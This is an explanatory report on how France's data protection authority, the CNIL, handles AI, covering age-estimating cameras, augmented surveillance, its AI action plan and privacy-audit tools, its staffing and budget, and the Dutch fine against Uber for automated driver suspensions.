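French tobacconists have used cameras that estimate whether a customer is old enough to buy tobacco, alcohol or gambling products. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025) explains that the software scans the customer's face and shows the seller a green or red light. The software's designers say it complies with the GDPR because it doesn't store the images or send them elsewhere.

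In July 2025, the CNIL rejected the use of cameras to estimate the age of tobacconists' customers as "neither necessary nor proportionate" (translated from the French quoted in Addictions France's *Caméras « augmentées » pour estimer l'âge*, 2025). The software can only estimate age, and tobacconists must still ask customers for proof that they are adults. Scanning every face therefore adds an intrusion without replacing the check. The charity Addictions France welcomed the decision and warned that sellers might use the cameras as an excuse not to apply the law.

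How the AI Act would classify these cameras is less clear. Estimating age from a face is biometric categorisation, but age is not among the traits that the Act bans systems from inferring. The cameras would be high-risk if age counts as a "sensitive or protected" trait. EU equality law protects people against age discrimination, but a recital in the Act points to the GDPR's list of sensitive data, which omits age. The CNIL would be responsible either way under the French plan.

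### Is the CNIL too permissive or too strict?

The CNIL's view of "augmented" cameras, its term for cameras that analyse images with AI, depends on how they are used. In a position published in July 2022, it accepted cameras that only produce anonymous statistics, such as passenger counts that direct people to emptier metro trains. ActuIA's *La CNIL publie sa position sur le déploiement des caméras augmentées* reports that the CNIL left it to public authorities to limit other uses to the most legitimate cases.

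Denis told the Assemblée nationale that the technology is not harmless even without facial recognition. Ordinary video surveillance is limited by the number of people watching the screens, while software can monitor every camera all the time. But Denis considers measuring crowd density less of a problem than identifying individuals, and wants Parliament to judge each use on its necessity and results.

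La Quadrature du Net and other civil-liberties campaigners consider the CNIL too permissive because it sets conditions for algorithmic video instead of opposing it. Some of the evidence at the hearing supported their view. The CNIL had advised the trial's software suppliers, at Parliament's request, before inspecting how the ministry and transport operators used the software. When the left-wing deputy Élisa Martin asked whether the CNIL had received the quarterly reports it was due, Denis thought some had arrived but could not say how many.

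Denis answered that the evaluation had been rigorous. The CNIL had received about 20 complaints and carried out about ten inspections during the Games, some of them on QR codes for venue access, and it made further checks afterwards. It found no breach, no use of the software for unauthorised purposes and no failure to delete data. This is a good answer on whether the trial followed the law, but it does not address the campaigners' main objection, which is to the law itself. The CNIL cannot overrule Parliament on that. The CNIL's uncertainty about the quarterly reports is harder to defend.

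Cities and security-minded politicians complain of the opposite. Pauget told Denis that the state encourages and subsidises towns to buy automatic number-plate readers, while the CNIL stops towns from using them. Denis replied that towns can use readers themselves to enforce paid parking, and can pay for readers that the interior ministry operates if the municipal police have no access to the data.

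Pauget has a point about the contradiction, but the CNIL did not create it. The remedy is for Parliament to change the law, and Pauget noted that a bill due in early 2026 would give municipal police access to the readers. The Nice decision supports the CNIL, since the judges agreed that a town cannot expand its surveillance powers just because its cameras can run new software.

The CNIL is more flexible about ordinary cameras. In 2025 it reminded several municipalities that they must assess the impact on people's rights if they have a very large number of cameras for their population and area, but it did not set a maximum.

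## The CNIL's AI action plan, public warnings and resources

Since 2023, the CNIL's AI programme has consisted mostly of advice for the companies and public bodies that build AI. Police systems have been a small part of the programme, and its central department has six people.

### The 2023 action plan

The CNIL set up its AI department in January 2023 with five staff, including lawyers and engineers. In its announcement, the CNIL (2023) cited a Conseil d'État study that recommended the CNIL become a supervisory authority under the future AI Act and coordinate the others. The government later adopted the first recommendation, but its plan gives the coordinating role to the economy ministry.

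The CNIL published its AI action plan on 16 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT. The CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) sets out four aims: understanding AI systems and their effects on people, guiding developers, supporting innovative companies, and auditing systems.

Under the first aim, the CNIL planned to study questions such as how developers collect public data from the web and what happens to the text people type into chatbots. Its innovation laboratory published a dossier on generative AI and, in July 2025, its first research on explaining AI systems' decisions.

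The second aim has produced the most material. Developers had told the CNIL that they did not know how the GDPR applied to training AI, since its principles are general and cover every kind of technology. By April 2024, the CNIL (2024) had presented eight guidance sheets on the subject. It completed the set of 13 in 2025 and added a checklist.

One of the 2025 recommendations explains when developers can rely on "legitimate interest", which lets them use personal data without asking for consent. They must have a legitimate aim, need the data to achieve it, and not harm people's rights disproportionately. Other recommendations explain how to inform people whose data a model may have memorised, and how to handle requests to correct or delete it. The recommendations cover developing AI, so they offer little help to a police force deciding how to use a finished product.

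For the third aim, the CNIL used its "sandbox", in which its staff advise a few projects without exempting them from any rules. After rounds on health and education, it chose AI in public services as the theme. It selected four projects, and its annual report lists three that it supported in 2024, from the employment agency France Travail, the Nantes metropolitan authority and the Paris transport operator RATP. The work covered questions such as how much human involvement in a decision counts as meaningful.

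The fourth aim was enforcement. The CNIL's priorities for 2023 were augmented cameras, AI used to detect social security fraud, and complaints. Several complaints concerned ChatGPT, and the CNIL opened an investigation into its developer, OpenAI. The main part of the plan that concerned policing was the CNIL's work on cameras, which included support for suppliers to the Olympics trial.

### How PANAME and the tracing tool work

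The GDPR covers a trained AI model only if the model itself contains personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that many models trained on personal data fall under the GDPR because they can memorise that data. Developers therefore need a way to check whether their models contain personal data.

In June 2025, the CNIL launched PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) with ANSSI, PEReN and Inria, the national computer science institute, to build a software library for such audits. In its annual report of May 2026, the CNIL still described the library as a future tool.

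Tests of this kind usually involve attacking the model. One method is to give a language model the start of a document from its training data and see whether it completes a real person's phone number. Another is to compare the model's confidence on records from its training data with its confidence on similar records outside that data. A consistent gap can reveal whose data the developer used. A successful attack is strong evidence that the model holds personal data, but a failed one proves less, because a better attack might succeed.

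Genmod, the tracing tool, traces copies of open models. Anyone can download such a model, train it further or merge it with another, and publish the result. If the original model memorised someone's address, models derived from it may contain the address too, and correcting the original will not change them.

Genmod, which the CNIL released as an experiment in December 2025, maps these family relationships. In August 2026, the CNIL automated its data updates and added an English version. A person who found their address in one model could use Genmod to identify related models and contact their publishers. Genmod only shows that models are related, so finding out whether a particular descendant contains the address would still require tests like PANAME's.

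### The 2025–2028 strategic plan

The CNIL published its current strategic plan in January 2025. Florent Boudié, who chairs the National Assembly's law committee, said at the Assembly's hearing of 17 December 2025 that the plan's three priorities were AI, the protection of young people online, and cybersecurity. The AI priority continues the 2023 work and adds the question of how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together.

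None of the three priorities is specifically about police systems. Cybersecurity overlaps with policing, since hackers had just broken into the interior ministry's systems and accessed the TAJ, the criminal records file. But the CNIL supervises the police mainly through ordinary inspections. Denis told the committee that the CNIL had inspected about 20 of the ministry's data-processing operations in the previous year.

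### Denis's warnings about AI

Denis told the same hearing that recent events confirmed the need to regulate AI. She cited bias, unexplained automated decisions with major effects, the manipulation of information, and risks to mental health, especially for young and vulnerable people. She also warned that employees can leak their organisation's data by using AI agents without checking that the agents are secure.

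Denis cited the Dutch benefits scandal as an example of bias, in which biased algorithms led officials to suspect people of fraud. She said the CNIL's main concern with anti-fraud tools is to prevent purely automated decisions. These are all harms that existing systems can cause, and Denis did not discuss the risk of losing control of more powerful AI.

Denis's next major hearing, on 15 April 2026, was before an Assemblée nationale inquiry into France's dependence on foreign technology. She said that giving schools American AI tools would deepen that dependence and could expose pupils' data to risks that are hard to control, although the GDPR does not in itself prohibit doing so.

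She also criticised a European Commission proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. Under the proposal, the same data could be personal for one company and anonymous for another, depending on whether each had reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The GDPR would no longer apply to the second company's use of the data, so this could reduce the CNIL's existing powers over AI.

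### Does regulation hold back French AI companies?

Denis rejected the idea that regulation had caused Europe's lag in AI. She told the December hearing that most of the regulation did not apply yet. She added that Europe has only 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 50% for the United States and 40% for China, so regulation is probably not the only factor. In her view, good regulation would also help companies by reducing public distrust.

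Guillaume Kasbarian, the centrist deputy who had questioned the number of regulators, asked how France could ensure its AI sector grew at least as fast as its neighbours'. The case against regulation is that start-ups must pay for legal advice before they have much revenue, and that unclear rules deter investors. Large American companies can spread the same costs over far more customers.

Denis's point about timing holds for the AI Act, whose high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, but not for the GDPR, which has applied since 2018 and which AI developers told the CNIL they found unclear. In April 2026, Denis acknowledged that the GDPR has costs and that they probably weigh more heavily on smaller organisations. She also said that studies have found more evidence of costs than of benefits, though she thinks companies overlook benefits such as better security and an advantage in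 tenders.

The venture capital figures are her best evidence. Europe was short of venture capital before either law existed, and a company that can't afford to train a model has a bigger problem than compliance. But the figures don't show how much regulation puts investors off. Her argument about distrust is weaker, since she told the same hearing that 80% of pupils already use AI.

Regulation is therefore probably not the main cause of the lag, but it does burden the small companies that France wants to help. Clear guidance from the CNIL can reduce that burden without weakening the rules.

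### Staff, budget and workload

| The CNIL in 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Staff | 303 |
| Budget | €30.2 million, including €26 million for pay |
| Complaints received | 20,150 |
| Complaints handled | 18,123 |
| Data breaches reported to it | 6,167 |
| Requests for advice handled | 1,351 |
| Inspections | 323 |
| Sanctions | 83, including €486.8 million in fines |

The CNIL's workload has grown faster than its staff, which numbered 198 in 2017. It received about 7,000 complaints a year before the GDPR. About 13% of its staff work in the directorate that handles complaints, which received roughly 500 new complaints per employee in 2025. Denis said in April 2026 that complaints in the first quarter were up 75% on the same period of 2025, and that she could not explain why.

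The AI department has gained only one person since 2023, and Denis writes in the annual report that it will need to grow. Earlier budget plans had provided for ten new CNIL posts in 2025, but the CNIL received six and assigned none to AI. It received no new posts in 2026. Fixed costs take up most of its non-pay budget and leave about €500,000 a year for new projects. The fines it imposes go to the state, so they don't pay for more inspectors.

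Denis told the inquiry that her British and German counterparts have three to four times as many staff for roughly the same remit. Her comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the British regulator also handles freedom of information, which is the job of a separate commission in France. Even so, six people is very few for an authority that would oversee 15 uses of AI. Inspectors and lawyers from other departments would help, as would engineers from ANSSI and PEReN, but the CNIL's own staff already have full caseloads.

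The CNIL began reviewing its priorities in autumn 2025 because its budget would not cover enough staff to keep pace with its work. Without new posts, it could inspect more AI systems only by working more efficiently or doing less other work.

### Why market surveillance is a different job

Data protection law regulates what an organisation does with people's data, while market surveillance regulates the product itself. When the police use face-matching software, the CNIL can already ask whether the law allows the search, whose photographs are in the database and how long the police keep them. As a market surveillance authority, it would also have to ask whether the software is accurate enough, whether the vendor tested it on suitable data, and whether officers can understand its results and overrule them.

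The data protection questions are largely legal, while checking accuracy takes engineers and test data. An accuracy check can also affect many more organisations, because an order to withdraw the product applies to every customer, not just to one police force told to stop using the software.

Denis calls market surveillance a "new profession" for the CNIL. She writes in the annual report that the guidance work will continue but is no longer enough. The CNIL would have to develop rules of good practice for each area it oversees, such as employment and border control, and then enforce them. In 2025 the CNIL set up a working group to learn from existing market surveillance authorities and to prepare with the other planned regulators.

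### Advising companies and punishing them

Denis told the April inquiry that the CNIL is not just a data protection policeman and that its goal is compliance, not punishment. She pointed out that the head of its legal support directorate was sitting beside her and that nobody from the inspections and sanctions directorate was. The two directorates are about the same size, with 19% and 18% of the staff.

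The CNIL's campaign on advertising cookies shows how the two roles can work together. It published guidelines, gave websites time to adapt, and then began inspections. The campaign led to 48 sanctions and €953 million in fines, and most sites now let visitors refuse cookies on the first screen. By the end of 2025, the CNIL had published much of its guidance on AI but had not imposed AI fines on that scale. Two cookie cases, against Google and Shein, made up almost 98% of the value of all CNIL fines in 2025.

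Combining advice and enforcement has drawbacks. A company that asks for advice may reveal a breach to the authority that can fine it, so the companies with the most serious problems have a reason not to ask. The CNIL may also be reluctant to punish a design it helped to shape, a concern that already applied to the Olympics cameras.

The CNIL's separate sanctions panel reduces this risk, but it cannot correct the chair's decision not to bring a case. Publishing the advice given to individual companies, with trade secrets removed, would help outsiders judge whether the CNIL was treating them too gently. The CNIL already publishes general lessons from its sandbox.

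### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about its drivers. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion fine Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The GDPR gives cross-border cases to the authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment, which for Uber is the Netherlands. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the CNIL worked with the Dutch authority during the checks, helped analyse the evidence and examined the draft decision. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million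 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for transferring data outside the EU.

Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and it could block accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while blocked. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, which with limited exceptions prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the process.

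Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human review. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the violations took place between 2018 and 2022 and have stopped. Uber's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

The GDPR already allows very large fines for automated decisions, whether or not the software counts as AI, but the drivers waited six years for this fine. The AI Act could make it easier for the CNIL to act directly, because it does not give cross-border cases to a single lead authority. The Act classifies software that evaluates workers or ends their contracts as high-risk, and the French plan assigns employment systems to the CNIL.

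The Law Enforcement Directive places a similar ban on fully automated decisions by the police, but national law can authorise them if it includes safeguards. As in the TAJ case, the CNIL could order changes but not impose a fine.
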